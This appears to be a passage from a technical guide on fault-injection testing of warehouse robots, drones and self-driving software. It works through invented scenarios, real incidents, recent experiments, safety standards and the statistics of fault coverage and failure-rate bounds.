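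A warehouse supervisor would have even less to do. Someone who watches one robot for eight hours a day would be present for a stale scan once in 25 shifts and for a failed stop once in 500 shifts, or about two years of work. Even during a stale scan she would have little to notice, because a robot driving on one through an empty aisle looks normal. If a picker steps out two metres ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, she has 1.3 seconds to see the problem and press the button. Rarer faults follow even more uneventful shifts, so she is likely to be least attentive when they occur.

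In Tempe, nobody had prepared for jaywalking, even though it is not rare. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Engineers could have pulled a dummy with a bicycle across a closed road at night, and would probably have found the gap within a few runs. Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's own assessment is right, engineers could have found and fixed the problem without a person in the road.

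An attentive supervisor prevents harm by pressing the button as a robot approaches a picker, but then nobody learns whether the protective stop would have acted half a second later. Suppose she intervenes in 40 of the 299 stale-data faults and the stop handles the other 259. Depending on how many of those 40 the stop would have missed, its failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 13 per cent, and the record cannot narrow that range. The manager could tell her to intervene later, which would reveal more about the stop but would let robots get closer to people.

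An automatic monitor avoids the problem of boredom. Koopman and Wagner recommend a simple one, built without machine learning, that shuts the vehicle down when it leaves defined safe limits. They report significant success with this approach, including an overspeed shutdown on an unmanned vehicle. But a monitor's intervention, like a person's, prevents testers from seeing what the robot would have done.

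### Crashes of Amazon's delivery drone

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone crashed in tests at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon, both when a fault arose unplanned and when staff had deliberately created a problem.

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was returning to its landing pad when it cut power to its propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings had made the software treat the drones as landed, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, RecallCheck's copy of the official record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

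The condition that triggered the wrong readings is less certain. Claims Journal describes light rain and, citing investigation documents, reports that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by it. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the investigators' final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Two crashes within four minutes suggest a common cause, and the update is the only established candidate.

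The previous model, the MK27, had two switches on its underside that pushed in when it touched the ground, and its software accepted a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. People familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that this backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

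Engineers can test for this kind of weakness on a bench by sending the flight software a false ground reading during a simulated flight and checking whether it cuts the motors. They don't need to know whether rain, dust or a programming error would produce such a reading in service. The test would show what happens after a wrong reading, but Amazon needed field experience to learn how often one occurs. FLYING reports that the company discovered a problem with dust and the altitude sensors only after flying in the Arizona desert.

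The third crash happened during a deliberate test on 21 February 2025. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon's staff were testing the MK30 drone's "safe contingent landing", an emergency procedure in which it looks for a clear place to land. They put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone over the MK30 while it hovered above the cart. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, started to oscillate and crashed. The investigators attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

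The staff had combined two conditions that might not have coincided in months of deliveries. The drone did not keep clear of the cart, and it took off again after a collision, which was not part of the plan. Nobody was hurt, but one aircraft was substantially damaged.

Nobody was hurt in December either, because those drones fell on a test range, but commercial drones fly over customers' neighbourhoods. In October 2025, two MK30s in commercial service flew into the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and both drones' batteries caught fire. FLYING reports that the crane's operator had felt the first impact and was investigating it when the second drone struck.

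### Where to provoke a fault

Engineers can choose among several settings, which differ in realism and in danger.

| Setting | What it can show | What it misses | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds in thousands of situations | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong | None to people |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing, communication faults and crashes on the robot's real computers | Real motion, braking and sensor behaviour | Very little if no motors are connected |
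| Restrained robot | Whether a stop command reaches the real motors and brakes | Stopping distance, skidding and shifting loads | Moving parts, or a restraint that gives way |
| Fenced site | The whole response at working speed, with dummies | The behaviour of real people, and conditions the site lacks | Damage to the robot, and injury if it leaves the site or someone enters |
| Supervised operation | The response in the actual building, on its floor and network | What the robot would have done after an intervention | Injury to people nearby |

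In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the robot's real computers to a simulated robot and building. The computers receive artificial lidar scans and send motor commands, but nothing moves. A restrained robot has its wheels off the floor or is tethered in place.

Engineers could learn something different from the stale-data fault in each setting. In simulation, they might delay the scans by a tenth of a second to ten seconds and find that the age check does not flag delays below one second. With the real computers, they might find that the check runs late when the processor is busy, which a simulation on a fast office machine would not reproduce. On a restrained robot, they might discover a brake relay that sticks. At a fenced site, they could measure how far a fully loaded robot travels before it stops. They would need to repeat that measurement on a wet floor to learn whether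 water near the loading doors doubles the distance.

It makes sense to use the settings in roughly this order, because the early ones cost less and the later ones can hurt someone. If the software mishandles a fault in simulation, engineers don't need to test that fault on a moving robot until they have fixed the software. But good simulation results cannot replace tests in the later settings. A simulation contains only what its makers put into it, and if they had assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks, it would not have revealed the gap in Uber's software.

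In supervised operation, engineers should introduce only faults that the robot has already handled at the fenced site, and only where a bad response would be harmless. For example, they might disconnect the wireless network while the robot is in an empty, closed-off aisle. Feeding it old scans while pickers are at work would expose them to the same danger that made waiting for the fault unacceptable.

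### When to avoid provoking a fault, and when to wait

Provoking a fault on the machine is too dangerous when the robot's response could hurt people or release more energy than the site can contain. Examples include disabling the brakes of a loaded robot on a ramp and short-circuiting its lithium battery indoors. The test is also too dangerous if the fault could disable the means of ending it. An engineer who feeds a robot old lidar scans, for example, cannot rely on its protective stop to end the test, because the stop uses the same lidar. She needs a separate switch that cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had disabled a separate safeguard, the Volvo's own warning and braking systems, while its software was driving. Uber made them available after the crash, and NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing on public roads.

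Engineers can often make a dangerous test milder by running the robot slowly or empty, but they then have to explain how the result applies to normal use. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that needs 10 centimetres to brake from 0.5 metres per second needs about 90 centimetres from 1.5 metres per second with the same braking force. A heavy load may also reduce that force, or the load itself may shift. When no version of the test is safe on the real machine, engineers are limited to simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests, and the operator has to accept a weaker claim about that fault.

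Waiting is reasonable for faults that are harmless, frequent and well recorded. Suppose each warehouse robot drives to its charger four times a day and misses the contacts once in 50 attempts. When it misses, it backs up and tries again. In six weeks the fleet would make 1,680 attempts and miss about 34 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Provoking misses on a stand would add little, and the manager could not learn from it how often they happen on her own floor with her chargers.

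Waiting is also unavoidable for some faults, however thorough the tests, because engineers can inject only what they can imagine or generate. But stale sensor data, lost connections and people in unexpected places are foreseeable, and an operator who waits for them to occur accepts an avoidable danger.

She should judge whether a fault is harmless by what would happen if the robot handled it badly. The warehouse robots lost their network connection 12 times in six weeks and stopped every time, so the fault looks harmless in the log. But a robot that kept moving towards a crossing where the network normally signals it to give way could have driven into a picker. She should therefore provoke lost connections on the test stand.

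## Designing and running a fault-injection campaign

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers introduce chosen faults in a planned series of tests and compare the robot's behaviour with and without them. One bad response is enough to reveal a weakness, but a good response can make the robot look safer than it is, because the fault may never have reached the software, the robot may never have come near the danger, or the engineers may have measured the wrong thing.

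The warehouse engineers start with a fault in which the lidar data freezes for 500 milliseconds as a person crosses the aisle. They run the test at the fenced site, with a dummy in place of the person.

### Choosing the fault and where to inject it

The faults should come from the hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone and work back to the causes. One entry for the warehouse robot is a collision with a person at working speed. Its possible causes include frozen lidar data, a brake that responds late and a map with a crossing in the wrong place.

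Published failures can help fill gaps in such a list. For *EAST*, a framework for testing robot arms in simulation, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 107 entries on failures and hazards from 15 papers. They kept the 81 that described a harmful consequence or a safety condition that a tester could check, and used them to define eight kinds of fault. The literature cannot cover the hazards of a particular building, though, such as the wet floor by the loading doors.

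Engineers then choose where to introduce each fault. The choice determines which parts of the robot the test leaves out.

| Injection point | Example for the warehouse robot | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The lidar driver's last scan repeats | The lidar itself |
| Messages between programs | A speed message contains an impossible value | The program that sends the message |
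| Computation | One bit changes in the route planner's data | Hardware that might have corrected the bit |
| Actuators | The brake command arrives 300 milliseconds late | The software that decides when to brake |
| Task commands | An order names the wrong aisle | The ordering system |

The fault has to enter upstream of the protection under test, which here is the check on the age of each scan. The engineers therefore place a small program between the lidar driver and the rest of the robot. On a signal, the program keeps sending the last scan, with its original time stamp, for half a second. Freezing the obstacle map that the navigation software builds from the scans would bypass the check.

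Koopman, Wagner and their colleagues at NREC had already used this kind of interception on many robots. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that changes selected fields in the messages of a running robot. Each instruction specifies the message type, channel, start and end times, field and new value. The values come from a dictionary of inputs that often cause trouble, such as the largest integer a variable can hold. Changing messages on a running robot would reveal more than sending false ones to an idle program, because robot software often needs a long start-up sequence before it responds and constant feedback from its surroundings afterwards.

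Over five years the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles, and found hundreds of bugs. One bug could make a robot's arm collide with its own base, and another let an unmanned ground vehicle exceed its safety-critical speed limit.

### Setting the timing, duration and severity

A fault can be harmless at one moment and dangerous a fraction of a second later. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a fresh scan and needs 90 centimetres to brake, so it stops within 1.05 metres. If a dummy on a rail enters its path 1.5 metres ahead, a robot with a working lidar stops 45 centimetres short. Every 100 milliseconds of frozen data after the dummy appears reduces that margin by 15 centimetres.

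| Start of the 500 ms freeze | Frozen time left when the dummy enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | None | Stops 45 cm short |
| 400 ms before the dummy enters | 100 ms | Stops 30 cm short |
| 250 ms before | 250 ms | Stops 7.5 cm short |
| 100 ms before | 400 ms | Hits the dummy at 0.6 m/s |

If the freeze starts after the dummy has entered, the repeated scan already shows the dummy and the robot stops normally. The engineers want the robot to stop at least 10 centimetres short of the dummy, and a freeze can prevent that only if it starts in the last 0.27 seconds before the dummy enters. A person pressing a button cannot reliably hit so short an interval, so one computer should trigger both the dummy and the freeze.

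The engineers also vary the duration of the freeze. At this distance, a 200-millisecond freeze always leaves at least 15 centimetres of clearance. Longer freezes are dangerous, even if they last long enough to trigger the age check, because the check in this example ignores delays below one second and the robot covers the whole 1.5 metres in that time.

### Stating the safety condition and running a matched trial

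Before the first run, the engineers write down a measurable pass condition. Here, the robot must stop before any part of it comes within 10 centimetres of the dummy. Every row of the table would pass a weaker condition such as "the software issued a stop command". The third row, where the margin was 7.5 centimetres, would also pass "the robot did not touch the dummy". The engineers should measure the distance with an overhead camera, because the robot's own estimate relies on the frozen lidar.

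Hutchison and colleagues checked for violations of safety conditions as well as software crashes. One such condition is that the robot must never move while someone is holding it in emergency stop, whatever input it receives. They point out that a vehicle that speeds near people can do much more harm than one that stops because its software crashed.

Thresholds need the same care. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, simulated an arm that picks up a block and puts it down elsewhere. The monitor reported a violent collision only above 3,000 newtons, which is 60 times the force limit for a Class I industrial robot. Joy set the threshold this high because normal grasping in the simulation produced forces of up to 2,600 newtons. This avoids false alarms, but a record with no violent collisions is then only weak evidence that the arm could not injure someone.

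For each run with the fault, the engineers make a matched run without it. They keep the route, load, speed and movement of the dummy the same, and leave the interception program in place but have it pass on every scan unchanged. If the robot stops only 5 centimetres short of the dummy in this run too, the freeze is not the cause of the small gap. The floor may be slippery, or the interception program itself may delay the scans. Alternating the two kinds of run prevents a draining battery or warm brakes from affecting only one kind.

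### Confirming that the fault and the danger occurred

An injected fault can be weaker than planned, as in Joy's experiment. The simulated arm was supposed to receive position data that was 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds old. But the software had stored only half a second of history when the planner asked for the data, so the delay never exceeded 0.5 seconds. All 15 runs with a language-model planner and all 15 with a scripted one succeeded. Joy found and reported the limit. Without that check, the arm would have appeared to tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds.

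Even the half-second delay barely tested the arm, because the block moved only 2.5 centimetres in that time and the gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 centimetres. The fault took effect, but not in a difficult situation.

The warehouse engineers therefore make two checks in every run. They record the scans entering and leaving the interception program and look for ten identical ones in a row, which is half a second of output at the lidar's 20 scans a second. They also use the camera to confirm that the dummy entered the path before the freeze ended. A run that fails either check cannot count as a success for the robot.

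Tian and colleagues use this principle to sort their tests into six outcomes. The table applies a similar scheme to 60 invented warehouse runs, 20 at each of the three start times above.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The equipment failed, for instance because the dummy's rail jammed | 2 |
| The recording did not confirm the freeze | 3 |
| The freeze was over before the dummy entered | 5 |
| The robot abandoned its delivery before reaching the dummy | 4 |
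| The robot met the danger and kept its distance | 16 |
| The robot met the danger and came within 10 cm or hit the dummy | 30 |

The robot failed in 30 of the 46 runs in which it met the danger, or 65 per cent. Dividing by all 60 runs would give 50 per cent, but would wrongly count the 14 runs without the danger as passes. Neither figure predicts how often the robot will fail in the warehouse, because the engineers chose the start times.

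### Repeating, recording and repairing

The engineers make several runs at each setting to see whether the robot responds consistently. For every run they save the software version, load, speed, floor condition, exact time the freeze began, both streams of scans and the video. In a simulation they also save the random seeds, which let a computer reproduce the same sequence of chance events.

Suppose they repair the robot by lowering the age check's limit from one second to 200 milliseconds. In the worst case, the freeze starts just before the dummy enters, and the robot reacts 200 milliseconds later than it would with fresh data. It then stops 15 centimetres short, which meets the condition.

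The engineers repeat the runs with the fault to see whether the repair works, and the matched runs without it to see whether the repair causes new problems. A stricter age check may stop the robot whenever a few scans arrive late, and a sudden stop can endanger someone walking behind it. The engineers should also move the dummy. If it enters 1.4 metres ahead, the repaired robot stops only 5 centimetres short of it, compared with 35 centimetres for a robot with a working lidar. They would then have to lower the limit on scan age further or slow the robot down.

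### What recent experiments measured

Two more experiments test the control software of robots and cars. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested a mobile robot in which a language model chooses among fixed skills and simpler software checks whether each skill may run. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used a language model to write fault tests for self-driving software. Much of the evidence from these experiments comes only from simulation.

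| Experiment | System under test | Real parts | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Two-armed robot with six handling tasks | None | Safety violations and task success, separately |
| Joy | Arm that moves a block | None | Task success and safety incidents |
| Hübel and colleagues | Mobile robot for search and inspection | None in the main fault tests; a four-legged robot in separate trials | Task success; time to a stop command |
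| Yuan and Kurdahi | Self-driving car | The car's onboard computer | Mission success |

Tian and colleagues made 200 runs with each of eight faults, 1,600 runs in total. The faults included hiding an object from the camera, leaving a word out of an instruction, changing an object's friction and delaying one arm. The robot violated a safety requirement in 699 runs (43.7 per cent). In 531 runs (33.2 per cent), it encountered the intended danger without a violation, and in the remaining 370 it failed at its task without a violation. They also made 1,600 matched runs in which the injection made no effective change, and recorded no false alarms. When they repeated the 1,600 injected runs with the same settings, they got the same results.

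The figure of 43.7 per cent depends heavily on the choice of faults. One fault makes the first arm release an object before the second is ready to take it. This fault applied to only one of the six tasks but caused a violation in all 200 of its runs. Without it, the figure falls to 35.6 per cent.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. With each of five very different faults, from a missing word to altered friction, the robot violated requirements in 33.5 or 34 per cent of runs. It may have violated some of them regardless of the fault. The matched runs may not rule this out, because Tian and colleagues count a safety failure only if the robot also encountered the injected danger. In a later set of 600 runs with no injected fault, they recorded no such encounters, so no run could count as a safety failure. The warehouse engineers should count every close approach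 in their matched runs, whatever its cause.

Hübel and colleagues injected faults such as outdated position data, blocked routes and false reports that the robot had arrived into 161 tasks in a text-based simulation. With a 27-billion-parameter language model, their design and a simpler one called ReAct both completed 62.9 per cent of tasks without faults. With faults, their design completed 56.7 per cent and ReAct 54.9 per cent. Each figure comes from 483 runs, so the 1.8-point gap could easily be chance. Faults increased the new design's lead from 5.0 to 6.6 points with a 9-billion-parameter model, but reduced it from about 10 points to 7 with a 4-billion-parameter model. The new design did better under faults at every model size, but these results are only weak evidence that it copes better with faults in particular.

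The text simulation also omits much of what can go wrong. Hübel and colleagues repeated 39 of the tasks in a simulator with motion and camera images. Of the 293 runs that had succeeded in text, only 168 (57 per cent) also succeeded in this simulator.

Their trials on a real four-legged robot included nine interventions during motion, in which an operator interrupted the robot or the engineers injected a timeout or a low battery reading. The local checks reduced the commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds, although the robot's body took longer to come to rest. After the interruptions and timeouts, the language model needed 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to choose its next action. A warehouse robot that waited for such a decision before stopping would travel another 5 to 6 metres. These results are a good reason to keep the stop separate from the language model, but nine successes rule out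 only failure probabilities above 28 per cent.

Yuan and Kurdahi tested driving software with hardware in the loop. In tests that engineers wrote by hand, overtaking succeeded 97 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of camera frames were dropped, but only 55 per cent of the time when 10 per cent were dropped. The success rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6 to 94 per cent. Tests that a language model wrote ranked the two manoeuvres in the same order, but overtaking succeeded 62 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of frames dropped, so an engineer who relied on these tests would have underestimated the damage.

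They estimate that the language model makes preparing a test 72 times faster, taking 10 minutes per fault type instead of an assumed 12 hours of manual work. The runs take as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types would shrink from 440 hours to 203.

### Random and targeted injection

Engineers can draw faults at random or search for those most likely to cause harm. If the warehouse engineers started the freeze at a random moment in a one-minute run, it would fall in the dangerous 0.27 seconds about once in 225 runs. They would need about 670 runs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting that window at least once. They can hit it nearly every time by triggering the freeze just before the dummy enters.

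Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, automated this kind of search for driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. At each moment, they calculated a safety margin:

margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

A fault is critical if the margin is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. In one simulated case, a car was driving at motorway speed when another vehicle moved into its lane and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. An error that raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash. If the same error had occurred a few seconds earlier, the car would have had far more room to recover.

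To find such moments, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. They based its structure on the driving software, from the sensors through planning to the steering and brakes. The network predicted how each fault would change the car's motion, so they did not have to simulate all 98,400 faults on their list, which would have taken 615 days. In less than four hours, their method selected 561 faults, of which 460 caused a hazard when tested. These 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

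Jha and colleagues also made 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards. The software recalculated its commands many times a second and smoothed out sudden changes, and most scenes left enough room for an error. Of the random single-bit errors, 1.93 per cent led to wrong commands, and the car recovered each time. The computer crashed or hung in 7.35 per cent of the injections. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle those cases, but that assumption needs its own injection tests.

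The contrast between 460 hazards and none exaggerates the advantage of targeting, because many of the random injections changed single bits in the processor, while the targeted ones corrupted the outputs of whole software modules. A random sample of 5,000 faults from Jha and colleagues' list of 98,400 would be expected to include about 23 of the 460 hazardous ones.

Later research has targeted faults within neural networks. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024) uses a mathematical criterion to find where in a network a fault matters most. It covers two driving systems, Learning by Cheating and OpenPilot, in different road and weather conditions, and evaluates ways to reduce the weaknesses.

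Random selection did better when Tian and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tests. Each method had 600 attempts, in five rounds. In the table, a combination is one task, one version of the control software and one kind of fault.

| Method | Valid tests | Safety violations | Combinations validly tested per round, out of 74 | Distinct patterns of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic selection (EAST) | 515 | 182 | 63 | 27 |
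| Random selection from permitted tests | 546 | 197 | 53 to 59 | 39 |
| First applicable rule | 600 | 248 | 12 | 8 |

The rule-based method found the most violations, but they repeated the same few patterns. Random selection found the most patterns, and systematic selection covered the most combinations. The number of violations alone is therefore a poor measure of a campaign.

Targeting helps most when dangerous cases are rare. About a third of Tian and colleagues' valid tests led to a violation, so random selection found many. Jha and colleagues found hazards in fewer than one in 200 of the faults on their list. But targeting can miss faults that the makers of the predictive model did not understand. An engineer with a limited budget can use most of it on targeted tests and reserve some runs for random ones. The two groups should be reported separately, because a failure rate calculated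 from cases chosen for their danger would greatly overstate the rate in ordinary operation.

### Separating task failure from danger

A robot can fail at its task safely. In one of Joy's tests, the fault corrupted the text of the language model's plans. The software rejected them, so the arm did not move and the model completed none of its 15 tasks. The scripted planner did not use the text format, so the fault could not affect it, and it completed all 15. Across all conditions, the language model succeeded in 44 per cent of runs and the scripted planner in 64 per cent, and this test accounts for the whole difference.

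The success rates in FaultGene and BT-Agent have the same limitation. When a car loses camera frames, abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre may be the right response. Engineers would need a separate record of collisions and near misses to find out whether doing so was dangerous.

A robot can also succeed at its task after doing something unsafe. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, 281 runs ended in success despite a violation. In one, the fault changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place, then corrected the mistake and finished the task. A placement error of more than 5 centimetres horizontally or 3 vertically counted as a violation. Such an error could be serious with an open container of acid but trivial with an empty box, so the number of violations is not the number of dangerous failures.

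### Realistic faults and combinations of faults

An injected fault can reach the software and still differ from the real fault in a way that changes the test result. The warehouse engineers repeat an old scan with its original time stamp. If the real bug in the lidar driver gives each repeated scan a new time stamp, the age check would catch the injected fault but miss the real one, however strict the limit. After the repair, the robot would pass the whole campaign and still drive into a picker when the real bug occurred.

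The engineers can reduce this risk by basing the injected faults on recordings of real ones, if the robots store such recordings, and by testing several versions of a fault when they don't know which is realistic. They could also add a second check that compares successive scans. A working lidar's readings vary slightly at random, so several identical scans in a row indicate a freeze even if their time stamps look current.

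Extreme values can mislead in the same way. A simple range check catches a speed reading of 900 metres per second, but it accepts a reading of 0.5 when the robot is moving at 1.5. A campaign that injects only impossible values therefore tests the range check and very little of the processing that follows it.

Most campaigns reasonably start with one fault at a time. Hutchison and colleagues report that bugs in robot software often depend on only a few inputs, and they cite earlier findings that one or two inputs cause many software errors. But safety functions exist to handle faults, so the most dangerous combinations often pair a fault with a failure of the function that should handle it. For example, a frozen lidar may be harmless until a busy processor delays the check on the age of its data.

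Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. With 40 faults, 20 runs per fault and two minutes per run, testing each fault alone takes about 27 hours. Testing all 780 possible pairs the same way would take 520 hours. The engineers should start with pairs in which one fault disables the protection against the other, and pairs with a common cause, such as a power dip that affects both the lidar and the computer.

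Tests of combined faults also need enough runs of each pair to be informative. Joy combined delayed data with a slipping grip in five runs per planner, and two of the five succeeded. Slipping alone at the same severity gave the same result. So few runs cannot rule out that the two faults make each other worse.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 requires a safety case and leaves much of the choice of tests to the developer. It lists many hazards and faults for the safety case to address, but sets no pass mark or minimum number of injections. The quality of a campaign therefore depends on whether the developer can justify the choice of faults to an independent assessor.

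For hardware, Part 2 of IEC 61508 highly recommends fault insertion, its term for fault injection, when a design relies on self-tests to detect at least 90 per cent of dangerous failures. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists fault injection among its test methods and recommends it more strongly for functions whose failure carries more risk. ISO 13849-2, on validating the safety-related parts of machine controls, calls for testing when analysis alone is not enough, and the tests can include simulated component faults.

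For a protective stop with two channels, such a test could disconnect one channel and check that the robot still stops. This is useful for a design that has to tolerate a single fault, but it would not reveal the danger of the frozen lidar, because both channels could work perfectly while processing the same outdated scan. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of injected faults as well as the certificate, and check whether the list includes wrong data from a sensor that appears to be working.

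## Combining injection results with operating records

Injection tests show how a robot responds to a fault but not how often the fault will arise in the warehouse. An operating record can supply that frequency, provided it includes the faults that the robot handled without trouble. For a single fault, the rate of dangerous failures is f × q, where f is how often the fault arises per robot-hour and q, one minus the coverage, is the chance that the robot mishandles it. The rate for the whole robot is the sum over all the faults it can have:

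f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

A fault that occurs once in 200 hours, and that the robot mishandles one time in 1,000, adds 5 dangerous failures per million hours. A fault that occurs once in 20,000 hours, and that the robot mishandles one time in ten, adds the same number.

### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

The idea of coverage comes from computers that switch to spare parts after a fault. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider used it in a 1969 conference paper on the reliability of self-repairing computers. Suppose two computers do the same job, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and a repair takes ten hours. If the other computer always takes over correctly when one fails, both are down at the same time about once in five million hours. If one takeover in 100 fails, the pair fails about once in 450,000 hours, and nine out of ten of those failures come from failed takeovers.

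Coverage is a conditional probability, so it has to be combined with the fault rate. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, noted that few studies of real systems had done this. They tested a prototype network of four computers from the European Delta-4 project. Each computer was connected to the network by a controller, which was supposed to disconnect the computer if it detected an error in the controller's own hardware. The researchers forced pins on 86 of one controller's chips to zero or one, up to three pins at a time, in nearly 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or some ten weeks of continuous testing.

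The first version of the system tolerated 85 per cent of the faults that took effect, and a later software release tolerated 90 per cent. With a new controller that used duplicated circuits to check itself, the system tolerated 99.55 per cent, all but 18 of 4,019. Arlat and colleagues put these figures into a model of the whole network and calculated, on optimistic assumptions, that the best version would run 2,000 times as long as a single computer before failing. But the 95 per cent limits on its coverage were 99.34 and 99.70 per cent, and that small uncertainty meant the factor could be anything from 800 to 4,000.

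Both f and q have to be based on the same set of faults. In a typical set of Delta-4 experiments, about 7 per cent of the injected faults never took effect, and Arlat and colleagues left them out when calculating coverage. An engineer who counts such faults as successes, but takes f from a log that lists only those that took effect, will underestimate the danger. The type of fault also matters. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, modelled permanent, intermittent and transient errors separately, and the Delta-4 team injected mainly intermittent faults because it considered them the most likely in service.

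A late response can also be a failure. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, extended the statistics to the time a system takes to handle a fault. The warehouse engineers should also count a stop that comes too late as a mishandled fault.

### A bound from 25 hours of tests and a clean log

Suppose the warehouse engineers want to bound q, the probability that the robot mishandles a given fault, for a brake controller that stops responding. A watchdog timer should cut the motor power when the controller's regular replies stop, and spring-loaded brakes then engage. The engineers freeze the controller 299 times at the fenced site, and the robot stops correctly every time. If it mishandled 1 per cent of these faults, the probability of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that q is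 at most 1 per cent.

Injecting the fault 299 times takes about 25 hours if each trial, including its matched run and the reset, takes five minutes. If the fault arises once in 10,000 robot-hours, the fleet would have to run for about 3 million robot-hours to encounter it that many times.

Much smaller campaigns give poor estimates of q. *ZOFI* (2019), which introduces a tool for imitating brief hardware faults, reports campaigns of 50 to 6,400 runs, with each size repeated ten times. The 50-run campaigns differed so much from one another that a tester could not trust any single one. Even if all 50 runs succeed, q could still be 5.8 per cent.

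We can bound f using the operating log. Suppose each robot's main computer records every missing reply from the brake controller, whether or not the watchdog acts, and the 8,400-hour log contains none. By the rule of three, f is at most 3.6 in 10,000 per hour. Multiplying this by the bound from the injection tests gives at most 3.6 dangerous failures from this fault per million robot-hours, or one in about 280,000 robot-hours. The fleet would need 840,000 incident-free hours, or eleven and a half years, to establish the same bound from operation alone.

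Each bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 10 per cent, and the joint confidence is at least 90 per cent. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence in the product can calculate each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, which raises the result to 5.4 in a million.

The bound on f depends on the log recording the fault reliably, which the same trials can test. *ProFIPy* (2020), on a tool for injecting software faults, describes a similar measure, the percentage of experiments in which the software failed and also logged at least one error message. The warehouse engineers can check how many of the 299 frozen controllers left a log entry. If only 240 did, the log misses about a fifth of these faults, and the bound on f rises by about a quarter.

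Frequent faults need more trials than rare ones. To keep one fault's contribution below a target rate, the number of trials without a mishandled fault must be about 3.0 × f / target. The table uses a target of one dangerous failure per million hours and assumes the robots record every occurrence of all three faults.

| Fault | Occurrences in 8,400 hours | Value used for f, per hour | Trials needed | Time at five minutes each |
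|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller stops responding | 0 | 3.6 in 10,000 (upper bound) | 1,070 | 89 hours |
| Network connection drops | 12 | 14 in 10,000 (estimate) | 4,300 | 360 hours |
| Lidar returns stale data | 42 | 50 in 10,000 (estimate) | 15,000 | 1,250 hours |

Few companies would spend 1,250 hours testing one fault at a fenced site. Most of the stale-data trials could be run as hardware-in-the-loop tests on several sets of computers at once, with fewer trials at the site to check the brakes.

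A full list might contain 40 faults. If the log would have recorded any of them and contains none, the rule of three applies to all 40 together, and their combined rate is at most 3.6 in 10,000. If the robot also mishandles each fault at most 1 per cent of the time, the combined rate of mishandled faults is at most 3.6 in a million. Adding 40 separate bounds of 3.6 in a million would instead give 1.4 in 10,000, which is not much better than the log's own bound. For all 40 bounds on q to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need 665 trials per fault instead of 299, or about 2,200 hours in total.

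Testers can save some of that time when they know how real faults divide among types. In stratified sampling, they test each type separately and weight the result by that type's share of real faults. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) and *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) present the statistics for estimating coverage this way.

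### Faults missing from the list

The improvement from one failure in 2,800 hours to one in 280,000 applies only to the injected faults. For any other fault, q is unknown and could be 100 per cent. The log is the only evidence about those other faults, so passing every injection trial does not establish the robot's safety either, and the bound for the whole robot remains one failure in 2,800 hours.

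David Powell, one of the Delta-4 researchers, called part of this problem "assumption coverage". As Freiling and Armknecht summarise it in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, a designer states precisely how components may fail, and the assumption coverage is the probability that this statement holds in reality. If a robot handles every fault its designers listed, but the list accounts for only 95 per cent of the faults that occur, its makers cannot claim more than 95 per cent coverage overall.

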